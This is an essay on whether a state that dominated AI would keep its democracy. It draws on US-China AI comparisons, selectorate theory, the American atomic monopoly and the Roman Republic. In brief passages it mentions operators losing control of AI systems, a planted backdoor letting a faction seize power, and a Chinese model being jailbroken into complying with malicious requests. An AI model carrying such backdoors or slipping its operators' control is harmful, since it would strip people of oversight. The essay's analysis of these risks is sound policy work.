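# Would a state that dominated AI keep its own political institutions?

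## What AI dominance is and why it bears on politics at home

AI dominance is a lead in advanced artificial intelligence so large that no other state can match the leader or stop it. No state has such a lead today, but much of American policy points toward one. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the case for winning rests mostly on what China might do if it got there first. The effect of winning on the winner's own politics gets less attention. A democracy that won would go on holding elections, changing presidents and arguing over who controls the AI systems, and within a generation or so all the leaders who had gained the lead would be gone. Would it still be a democracy decades later?

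"Dominance" often implies something stronger, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead that would let its holder overpower every rival if it chose to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who believe in such a lead expect it to arise. AI systems take over AI research, so human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and whoever gets there first, even by a small margin, pulls away faster and faster. The leader uses the same systems to develop missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and huge drone swarms. It can then shut down every other country's AI programme, by threat or by force. This account assumes that the operators keep control of their own systems, which many researchers doubt. If they lose control, the politics of the winning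 state hardly matter.

A country could have AI dominance without a decisive strategic advantage, for instance if it were years ahead of everyone in AI but still deterred by a rival's nuclear submarines. The United States has neither, since its models lead by months and Russia and China can still retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. The newest, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026), puts the gap at up to nine months. At that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 47. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026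 and found it about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, ranging from four to fourteen.

The gap can nearly disappear when it is measured in points instead of months. In early October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's scored 83.4. In April Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. But on a test where the scores are 47 and 65, the lower score is 28% below the higher one. The percentage depends heavily on the test, and a test on which the best models all score in the eighties probably leaves little room for a real difference to show.

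The gap is also hard to measure in months, because developers release models in jumps and a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst must then measure from the American model just below or just above, which overstates or understates the gap, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. The lag of six to seven months that Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is between models that anyone can download and models that companies keep to themselves, not between countries, and it covers only hacking skills. CAISI compared only models that developers had released to the public, so nobody outside the companies knows how large the gap is between unreleased ones.

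Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by the middle of September. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between the US and China "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

If anything turns a lead of months into dominance, it will probably be computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. American policy also has no obvious stopping point. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer, and Qian concludes from the policies themselves that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". A government that keeps widening its lead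 on that principle is heading for dominance, even if dominance is not its stated aim.

### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, is the fullest recent statement of the case, though the company has money at stake. It presents two scenarios. In the one Anthropic wants, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese firms' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and curbs distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China doesn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set the rules. In the other scenario the United States does little, Chinese laboratories stay a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply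 abroad.

Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking the first scenario safer. Political systems shape the rules for the technology they produce, so a regime that uses AI for repression will build and export repressive tools. A close race also tempts both sides to skip safety work, and Anthropic thinks Beijing is easier to talk to about safety when it is well behind. Some of the supporting evidence comes from CAISI, which found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. This finding is evidence of how the two countries' companies behave now, but it is little help in predicting how their governments would behave with a two-year lead.

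The company sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it asks the government to restrict its competitors' supplies, protect its products from copying and promote American AI abroad. The argument may still be right, but a reader should expect the selection of facts to favour it.

A 12-to-24-month lead is not yet dominance as defined above, since China would reach the same capabilities a year or two later. Anthropic rejects the image of a race with a finish line. But it expects the lead to grow, because more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and the resulting models help to build their successors. If this process worked as Anthropic describes, the lead would grow beyond two years.

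Anthropic mentions the politics of the winning state once, when it lists four fronts of the competition: the ability of the models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and "resilience", meaning political stability through the economic upheaval. It says it will not focus on the fourth. Elsewhere it argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers to watch and repress people, and that powerful AI may remove that dependence. Anthropic has the Chinese Communist Party in mind, but the argument also applies to democracies, where a president or a general could stop needing enforcers in the same way.

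### The objection that the winner may change

The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks whether anyone has justified the belief that American artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do, would be better than Chinese AGI. Its author, who is neither American nor Chinese, grants for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the state that built it, but says the belief that an American system would be better looks like an axiom.

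Several readers answered with checks and balances, the powers of legislatures, courts, states, officials and voters to stop or remove a ruler. Americans have more of these than the Chinese do, as well as a free press, so someone who tried to concentrate power with an early AGI would meet more resistance. One reader added that a lot can change every four years, which gives the population a few chances to correct course before anything becomes permanent. This is probably the best reply available, but it is also the strongest support for the objection, because if the country can change direction every four years, the government that holds the lead in ten years may have little in common with the one that won it. The same reader conceded that Donald Trump was trying to weaken these checks.

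Amadori and colleagues, who approach the question from the military side, also find it unclear whether a state that "wins" could stay stable inside, "especially in the case of democracies". Whoever controls the winning AI system could subvert any existing political or military authority, perhaps through a backdoor that an engineer had planted, and a group with that much power would have little to fear from courts or voters. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman cite the concentration of power as one reason not to race at all.

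An American lead could still be safer than a Chinese one, even if American institutions decayed somewhat, because a one-party state starts with fewer institutions able to stop a ruler. How likely this is depends on how long democracies tend to last, for which there is a long statistical record. Arguments for a democratic lead mostly compare the two countries as they are today, but what matters is how they will compare after the lead has lasted thirty years.

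### Whom a ruler needs

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to process them, workers to turn up and taxpayers to pay, and any of these people can refuse. An AI-dominant state can be compared with earlier states by how much it depends on this cooperation, and political scientists have a theory of what happens when that dependence shrinks.

*The Logic of Political Survival*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. A leader can spend revenue on private rewards for the coalition or on things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts. If the revenue is 10 billion dollars and the coalition has 1,000 members, each can get up to 10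 million dollars, and buying their support is the cheapest way to stay in power. If the coalition has 50 million members, each can get at most 200 dollars, and the leader does better to build roads. So rulers who need fewer supporters serve fewer people, whatever their characters.

Loyalty also depends on the ratio *W*/*S*, because a supporter who deserts to a challenger risks exclusion from the next coalition. If the challenger would pick 1,000 people more or less at random from a selectorate of 10 million, the deserter has a one in 10,000 chance of being included, so it makes sense to stay loyal even to a bad ruler. In a democracy the coalition is about half the selectorate, so the chance is about one in two and a supporter loses little by deserting.

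Even dictators today rely on supporters who could abandon them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this reliance would mostly disappear if AI systems that obey the ruler did the work of the army, the police and the civil service. A regime could also store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so the workforce's loyalty would not fade over time or between generations, as people's can.

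The theory fits democracies less well than it seems to. An automated army doesn't change the number of votes a candidate needs to win an American election, so *W*, the size of the winning coalition, stays the same. But it does reduce the number of people who must go along if the loser decides to ignore the result. An elected ruler's coalition stays large only as long as that second number is large enough to enforce the rules. In any dominant state, it therefore matters most how many people could have refused to go along, and whether dominance changed that number. The ruler would also still depend for a while on the engineers, chip factories and power stations that keep the automated systems running, though how long is a guess.

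### How a dominant state could change

Elections are the most ordinary route. Electoral turnover replaces one party or leader with another, and it may lead to a policy reversal, in which the new government undoes what the old one did. A government can also reverse itself. Suppose a president promises allies a share in the leading system and a say over its military use, and they stop building their own. Four years later, a successor who won a fair election withdraws both promises in a week. The withdrawal is constitutional, but it leaves the allies with no system of their own to fall back on.

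Capture means that someone gets hold of the AI assets, which are the models, chips, data centres, staff and access rights that give control of advanced AI. In executive capture, the head of government controls these assets and other institutions can no longer check that control. A president might move the leading model into a White House office, classify everything the office does with it and refuse to let Congress question the staff. In factional capture, a party faction, an agency, an army command or a company's leadership gains the same unchecked control. For example, the executives of the firm that trained the model might keep the only working credentials and refuse to give them to a new administration.

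Succession can go wrong without anybody planning it. Today, if a president fell gravely ill after a disputed election and two people claimed the office, thousands of officers and officials would each have to decide whom to obey, and their hesitation would give a court time to rule. If a few technicians controlled access to an automated army, the office might go to whichever claimant reached them first.

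Drift is slow change in who holds power, without a coup or any single decision to end democracy. For example, each year the legislature renews an emergency power over the data centres, with less debate than the year before. Agencies replace retiring inspectors with AI systems. Judges defer on evidence too secret or too technical for them to assess. After twenty years people still vote, but their votes decide very little. Democratic backsliding can look much the same from outside, but in backsliding an elected government gradually weakens the elections, courts, press or legislature that could remove it.

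### What earlier cases can show

No state has been through any of this with advanced AI, so the evidence comes from states and disputes that share some part of the situation. The United States alone had the atomic bomb after 1945, under an elected president. Rome and Britain each dominated their rivals for a long time, with opposite results at home. The Soviet Union in 1953 and China today are examples of states whose leaders change without elections. American AI policy, which has been through changes of power since 2023, and Anthropic's court fight with the Department of War both involve AI itself. The remaining evidence consists of a detailed argument that a few people could seize a state with AI, statistics on how long democracies last, and proposals for keeping control divided. Each piece of evidence bears on at least one of the routes above.

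Historical cases can show that something is possible and how it happened step by step, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is, because there are very few of them and the well-known ones aren't representative. People study Rome partly because its republic fell, and they write less about dominant states where little changed.

The cases are also lopsided in a more important way, because every earlier ruler needed soldiers and officials who could refuse. If a republic collapsed despite that, the warning applies at least as strongly to an AI-dominant state, where the same ambitions would meet less resistance. A dominant state that kept its constitution is reassuring only if its rulers held back for reasons other than needing people, or if an AI-dominant state would still need them.

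## The American atomic monopoly and presidential control of the bomb

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. No democracy has come closer to the position that advocates of AI dominance hope for. American politics went on much as before. The Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1946 and lost them in 1948, when Harry Truman kept the presidency although most newspapers had expected him to lose.

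That is reassuring, but Truman was president for the whole period, so the monopoly never passed from one president to another. The president's power to order a nuclear attack on his own authority also began in those years and outlasted the monopoly, as did a system of secrecy that kept most of Congress from knowing how many bombs the country had.

### A small and secret arsenal

The monopoly rested on very few weapons. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet from the 1990s, lists two bombs in 1945 and 170 in 1949. The 1949 figure covers the whole year, so it may include bombs built after the Soviet test. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard collection of American statistics, gives higher numbers throughout. The official count is probably more reliable, since it comes from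 the department responsible for the weapons. Both series grow slowly at first and then fast.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total explosive power in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Even these bombs were not ready for use. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the early bombs were stored as parts, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a military committee under an air force general, Hubert Harmon, concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. So the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world but probably still lacked a decisive strategic advantage.

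Hardly anyone outside the government could have worked out the size of the American stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, who had been the main author of the law on atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew, and he thought the question of disclosure went to the heart of democratic government. The government did not release its yearly totals for 1949 to 1961 until December 1993, going by the date in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

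### How Congress took the bomb from the army

The army had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and it expected to keep a large say in atomic energy. In October 1945 the War Department drafted a bill for a powerful atomic commission close to the military, and Truman urged Congress to create one. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how the plan failed. The House sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee, which worked smoothly with the department. In the Senate, several members objected that sending it to the equivalent committee would suggest that atomic energy was only for war. McMahon, then a freshman senator, proposed a special committee instead, and the Senate created it and made him its chairman.

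His committee's bill put the weapons under civilian control. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, objected, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Senate passed the bill anyway on 1 June 1946, the House followed on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. Less than a year after Hiroshima, Congress had taken the bomb away from the Army, which had built it, and had rejected the bill that Truman first backed.

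Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a five-member Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's fissionable material and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and their five-year terms ran out in different years, so a new president could not replace them all at once without cause. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. A committee of military officers could appeal the commission's decisions to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take the matter to the president for a final ruling.

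Congress also created an oversight committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either house, and the commission had to keep the members "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service calls it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress, but it was fairly passive from 1947 to 1949, which covers most of the monopoly, and began to press the commission hard only at the end of 1949. It had the most power over money, construction and the exchange of data, which by the 1950s it decided jointly with the executive, but it never had a vote on whether to use the bomb.

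The law restricted the generals' control of the bomb much more than the president's. It allowed him to direct the commission, "from time to time", to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he judged necessary for national defence. Civilian custody therefore lasted only as long as the president wanted it.

Britain lost its say over the bomb in the same years. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed at Quebec that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a page on The President and the Bomb, a history website about launch authority, describes how this promise was weakened and then dropped. By early 1946 it had been reduced to "prior consultation", and a new agreement in January 1948 cancelled it. In 1950 Truman offered the British prime minister only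 his "desire" to keep him informed. The 1946 Act also barred the commission from sharing even industrial know-how with other nations, though British scientists had helped to build the bomb. The Democrats held the White House throughout, so Britain lost its veto without any change of party in Washington.

### Truman keeps the bomb from the military

The armed forces never accepted civilian custody of the bomb, and in 1948 they tried to end it, as the excerpt from historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) describes. Communists had taken over Czechoslovakia in February, and by summer the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. On 21 July, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal went to the White House with the army and air force secretaries and asked for custody of every bomb in the stockpile.

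His case was serious. If one organisation held the weapons and another had to drop them, the two might struggle to coordinate in a surprise attack. Crews who might have to use a bomb should handle it beforehand. The military could also spread the weapons among bases, ready for the president's order, and its experience with them would improve later designs. A participant's notes in the National Security Archive's *Atom Bomb Custody* (1948) list the responsibility of the user first.

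David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that only his staff had the expertise to look after the weapons safely, and that the real issue was civilian versus military control. In his diary (copy in National Security Archive, 1948), he also noted a practical answer to Forrestal, which was that the law already let the president transfer the weapons if he thought an emergency required it.

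Stuart Symington, the air force secretary, then compared the bomb to a company's goods, which improve once salesmen take them on the road and hear customers' complaints. Truman told him, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." It killed women, children and unarmed people, he said, and the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, complained that 98% of the atomic energy money went to weapons, which made no sense if the country would not use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had turned the request down.

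Truman publicly defended the decision on 24 July, arguing that a free society places civil authority above military power and that civilians should therefore control atomic energy (Truman Library, 1948). His private reasons were more personal. Wellerstein shows him repeatedly telling the commissioners that he had ordered the use of the bomb once and never wanted to do so again. The meeting went badly for Forrestal largely because his colleagues sounded eager. Under a different president, the same law and arguments could easily have led to the opposite decision.

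### NSC-30 and the president's sole authority

Custody rules determined who held the bombs, but nobody had formally decided who could order their use. Truman had not personally issued the order to bomb Hiroshima. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) finds in *All the King's Weapons* that Groves drafted it, and that the secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved it. Groves later described Truman's part as "noninterference". This changed on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall answered that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

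For almost three years the rule rested only on that order and on civilian custody of the weapons. In May 1948 Royall asked the government to clarify whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could use the bomb on their own initiative, or whether the decision belonged to the president or "some other agent of the government". The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it.

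The National Security Council answered in September with *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually known as NSC-30. The council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, refused to decide in advance whether or when the United States would use the bomb, and left the decision to the "Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". Truman tacitly approved the top-secret paper.

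This was the most democratic of the options Royall had named, because it left the choice with an elected official. But the paper never mentions Congress, and it treats voters as a problem. The council's staff worried that a debate would put a moral question to Americans before they understood what was at stake for their security, and thought that if the people were to decide at all, they should do so during an actual emergency. Allen, in his *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (1948), warned of the opposite pressure. He thought the public might force the use of the bomb even if the president was against it, because it would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could prevent.

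In 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of the atom bomb. *The President and the Bomb* points out that no such law existed. Officials had made the rule by directive, and the argument that it follows from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief came later. Truman wanted the rule to stop generals from using the bomb on their own authority, but every later president inherited it, including those who did not share his feelings about the bomb.

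### What outlasted the monopoly

Civilian custody did not last. From 1951 Truman let the military hold no more than nine complete weapons, but in September 1952 he approved a plan to give the Department of Defense custody of stocks abroad and some at home. Dwight Eisenhower's administration gradually extended military custody, and by January 1961 the armed forces held about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons. Civilian custody had become impractical because bombs now came with their nuclear cores sealed inside and the government feared a sudden Soviet attack. Eisenhower also approved "predelegation", which gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies.

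The White House has changed party eleven times since Truman, and no president has given up sole authority over nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy thought there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, only that "History had given him this power." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) and *Defense Primer* (2024) both treat the authority as inherent in the office of commander in chief, and the defence department reaffirmed it in November 2024. The network that serves it consists of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the department is replacing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (January 2026). A 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites found 61% of Americans uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it, without success.

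Secrecy also lasted. The 1946 Act had created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons unless the commission chose to release it. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face life imprisonment, or death if the jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the commission employed, and of its contractors' staff before they saw restricted data. Officials could also use the rules against dissenters. In 1954 the commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, after a hearing that dealt partly with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

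The same rules shut out most of Congress. Symington, whose sales talk had irritated Truman in 1948, later became a senator and sat on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971. Six years later Congress abolished the joint committee and gave its work to other committees (U.S. Congress 1977).

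### Whether the bomb damaged the constitution

The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb changed the whole presidency. The Manhattan Project had succeeded after spending about two billion dollars without most of Congress knowing what the money was for. Wills thought that later governments copied this pattern, with secret agencies, secret budgets and a permanent state of emergency. People came to treat the president as commander of the nation, though the constitution makes him commander only of its forces. In December 2008, for example, Vice-President Dick Cheney defended the administration's wartime powers by pointing out that a president could launch a nuclear attack without asking Congress or the courts, which makes it seem odd that he should need permission for anything smaller.

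In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, who teaches English at Harvard, argues that the American constitution puts two checks on war. Congress must declare it, and a large part of the population must agree to fight it, a principle she finds even in the Second Amendment's right to bear arms. A nuclear weapon lets a few people kill millions without either kind of consent. Scarry concludes that a country that puts such weapons under one person's control is a monarchy in the area that matters most, however that person is chosen. Her second check is what this report calls dependence on cooperation.

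Sceptics can answer that presidents were taking the war power from Congress regardless of the bomb. James Polk provoked a war with Mexico in 1846 by sending troops into disputed territory. Truman fought in Korea from 1950 with conventional weapons and a conscript army. That war is hard to reconcile with both authors' arguments, because Truman needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers and got them without a declaration of war. Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment also fits poorly with that of the Supreme Court, which in 2008 interpreted it mainly as a right to own a gun for self-defence.

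Defenders of sole authority usually argue that a president must be able to act quickly. A missile from Russia can arrive in about half an hour, too soon for Congress to debate and vote. This is a strong argument for letting a president retaliate alone but a poor one for letting him strike first alone, and some of the bills in Congress would restrict only a first strike. The need for speed also doesn't explain where the rule came from. Officials adopted it when no other country had a bomb and American teams needed two days to assemble one, although Royall was already thinking about a sudden attack.

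Wills and Scarry seem to be right that the bomb removed Congress from the gravest decision a government can make and gave secrecy a permanent basis in law. Their account of the causes is less convincing, because the Cold War and its large standing forces would probably have strengthened the presidency even without the bomb. They also do not show that presidents used the bomb to hold on to office. Congress could have passed a statute at any time since 1948 to change the rule that the president alone decides whether to use the bomb, but it has chosen not to.

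### Control of the bomb when the presidency was in doubt

Truman had no vice-president from April 1945 to January 1949, which covered most of the American atomic monopoly. Under a law he signed in July 1947, the next in line was the Speaker of the House, Joseph Martin, a Republican from Massachusetts. If Truman had died during the Berlin blockade in 1948, control of the world's only atomic arsenal would have passed within hours to a leader of the other party whom only one congressional district had elected. Martin might have reversed Truman's custody decision and his refusal to think about using the bomb again.

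Control of the bomb first passed between parties in January 1953, when Eisenhower succeeded Truman, and nobody disputed the transfer. Truman had learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president, but the Atomic Energy Commission briefed Eisenhower before he took office. In November 1952, it sent an official to his golf club in Georgia to tell him about the first test of a hydrogen device, held at the start of that month. The election's effect showed over the next eight years, as Eisenhower reversed much of Truman's policy on custody. He needed no new statute to begin, because the 1946 Act had left the choice to the president.

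In August 1974, Richard Nixon was about to resign over Watergate, was drinking heavily, and had worried some of those around him. According to press reports soon afterwards and his own later account, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, especially a launch order. Historians rely mostly on these accounts and not on a written order, so it is uncertain exactly what he said and to whom. Under the 1952 arrangement, a launch order passed through the defence secretary, but his authority came from the president and he could not veto the order.

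After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away with the card carrying his nuclear codes. Knight-Boyle reports that the FBI later found the card in a hospital bin. For a few hours it was unclear who could have used the president's authority over nuclear weapons, though nobody had tried to take it from him.

The most recent scare came on 8 January 2021, two days after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and asked what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a launch. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that Milley then called in the senior officers who handled launch orders, reviewed the procedure with them and told them to make sure he was part of it.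 That September Milley told Congress that he was not in the chain of command but was in the "chain of communication" as the president's military adviser. He said he had told Pelosi that the president alone could order a launch but needed others to carry it out.

Milley's critics thought a general had put himself between the commander in chief and the weapons, while his defenders thought he had reminded officers of the existing rules. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to stop a president, so the safeguard was officers' willingness to pause and make a telephone call. That is uncomfortable because officers who can block a reckless order can also block a lawful one, and Truman had been trying to prevent military control of the bomb. Still, it was probably the only safeguard that could have worked in time in 1974 and 2021.

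### How far the comparison with AI holds

The bomb was useless for ruling at home. A president couldn't use it to win a Senate vote, arrest an opponent or run a factory. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three on 2 June, and he returned the mills at once, although the United States had 841 atomic weapons by the end of that year. The survival of American elections after 1945 is therefore weak evidence that they would survive AI dominance. Truman still needed steelworkers, police officers, tax collectors and a majority of the electoral college. A president with an automated army and civil service would need far fewer of these people.

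Using the bomb also required people. Forrestal wanted the military to have custody because crews had to practise with it, and people still have to pass on a launch order and turn the keys. The checks of 1974 and 2021 depended on those people. If the chain of command were automated, a worried Speaker might have no one to call.

Other parts of the atomic history apply better to AI. Truman claimed sole authority over the bomb to prevent its use, but the same rule let his successor permit its use in advance. Anyone who would trust a president with exclusive control of a leading AI system because of that president's character also has to consider the next several presidents. Civilian custody of the bomb was a weak safeguard because the president it was meant to restrain could end it. Congress wrote careful rules about commissioners' terms, party balance and inspection, but let the president transfer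 the weapons to the military whenever he thought it necessary. A law that kept AI models out of the Pentagon but let the president transfer them in an emergency would have the same weakness. Symington's eighteen years of ignorance also show that legislators cannot check a programme when they do not know how large it is.

The case is also limited by its length. The monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union built its own bomb, so it is unknown how American institutions would have fared after thirty years without a nuclear rival. The period after the main threat faded provides a partial test. In 1948 Truman promised that the need for atomic secrecy would disappear when other nations joined in controlling the weapon. After the Cold War the arsenal did shrink, from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 3,748 in 2023, but the president kept sole authority over it.

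## Rome and Britain as dominant powers

Rome and Britain each outmatched their rivals for about a century, far longer than the American atomic monopoly lasted, and their politics moved in opposite directions. When Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, it elected its highest officials every year, but by 27 BC one man commanded most of its soldiers. When the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, Britain had the world's strongest navy, and roughly one man in eight could vote in parliamentary elections. By 1928 nearly every adult could vote.

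### What conquest did to the Roman Republic

In 146 BC Roman armies destroyed Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, and the Greek city of Corinth. After that, no state around the Mediterranean could match Rome. At home, citizens elected two consuls a year, who led the government and the armies, and either could block the other. Ten tribunes, whose job was to protect ordinary citizens, could veto almost any public act. The Senate, a council of about 300 men, most of them former officials, guided public spending and foreign policy. These arrangements suited short wars, in which a consul led an army of farmers out in spring, brought it home in autumn and returned to private life.

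Conquest changed what the Roman government needed from its citizens. Rome took so much treasure from Macedon that in 167 BC it stopped collecting the direct tax on citizens, and it did not resume for more than 120 years. The provinces paid instead. The Senate still needed citizens to fight, but wars in Spain and the east now kept them away from home for years at a time. According to Wikiwand's *Crisis of the Roman Republic*, many of their farms went bankrupt, while freed slaves from the conquered lands added to the poor. Meanwhile, rich men occupied state-owned land.

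Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune, tried to reverse this in 133 BC. He proposed to enforce an old limit of about 125 hectares of public land per person and give the surplus to poor citizens, partly because the army recruited only men with some property. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill, and Tiberius persuaded the assembly to vote him out of office, which had never been done before. The last king of Pergamum, in Asia Minor, had just left his kingdom to Rome, and Tiberius claimed its treasure to equip the new farmers. Foreign wealth allowed a tribune to pay for a policy without asking the Senate. When Tiberius stood for a second term, against custom, a group of senators clubbed him and some 300 of his supporters to death.

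His brother Gaius, tribune in 123 and 122 BC, added cheap grain and new colonies to the programme. He died in 121, when a consul sent archers against his followers. Armies had not yet taken part in the Republic's political violence. *Mortal Republic*, a World History Encyclopedia review of the historian Edward Watts's book, traces that violence to the careers and deaths of the two brothers.

### From long commands to one-man rule

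A consul's single year was too short for a war overseas, so the Senate or the assembly extended generals' commands. Gaius Marius held the consulship five years running, from 104 to 100 BC, while Germanic tribes threatened Italy. In 107 he had opened the army to volunteers without property. These men had no farm to go back to, and the state gave them no pension, so they looked to their general for land. The general needed political allies to get it. In 103 a tribune allied with Marius passed a law giving his veterans plots in Africa.

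The break came in 88 BC. The Senate had given the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla the command against Mithridates, a king in Asia Minor, and the war promised rich plunder. Sulpicius, a tribune, used street violence to get the assembly to transfer the command to Marius. Sulla went to his six legions at Nola, in southern Italy, and told them what had happened. The ancient historian Appian writes that the soldiers, fearing Marius would take other men east instead, urged Sulla to lead them to Rome. All but one of his senior officers refused to go. The soldiers went anyway and took the city, and Sulla had his enemies outlawed.

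This was factional capture by an army command. Sulla needed only the legionaries' support, not that of the voters or the officer class. After he left for the east, his opponents seized Rome, and he returned to win a second civil war in 82 BC. As dictator he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, settled his veterans on confiscated land, weakened the tribunes and made it treason for a governor to lead an army out of his province without permission. He then resigned. Within ten years of his death in 78 BC, politicians had undone his restrictions on the tribunes, but they could not undo the precedent of taking power with an army.

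Gnaeus Pompey, the next great conqueror, did not follow it. He came home from the east in 62 BC, disbanded his army as soon as he landed, and asked the Senate for land for his men. The Senate stalled for more than two years. Pompey then made a private alliance with Julius Caesar and the rich senator Marcus Crassus. Caesar became consul for 59 BC, got the land law through by force and took a five-year command in Gaul, which his allies later renewed. By 50 BC he had led the same army for almost nine years, doubled its pay and made many of its men rich.

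Caesar's enemies wanted him to give up the army before he stood for election again. As a private citizen he would have been open to prosecution for what he had done as consul. *The Long View* (2019), a review of Tom Holland's history *Rubicon*, says that Caesar "was in grave danger of being sued". A conviction could have ended in exile. In December 50 BC the Senate voted by 370 to 22 that Caesar and Pompey should both disarm, but the presiding consul ignored the vote. In January Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the river that marked the edge of his province, with one legion.

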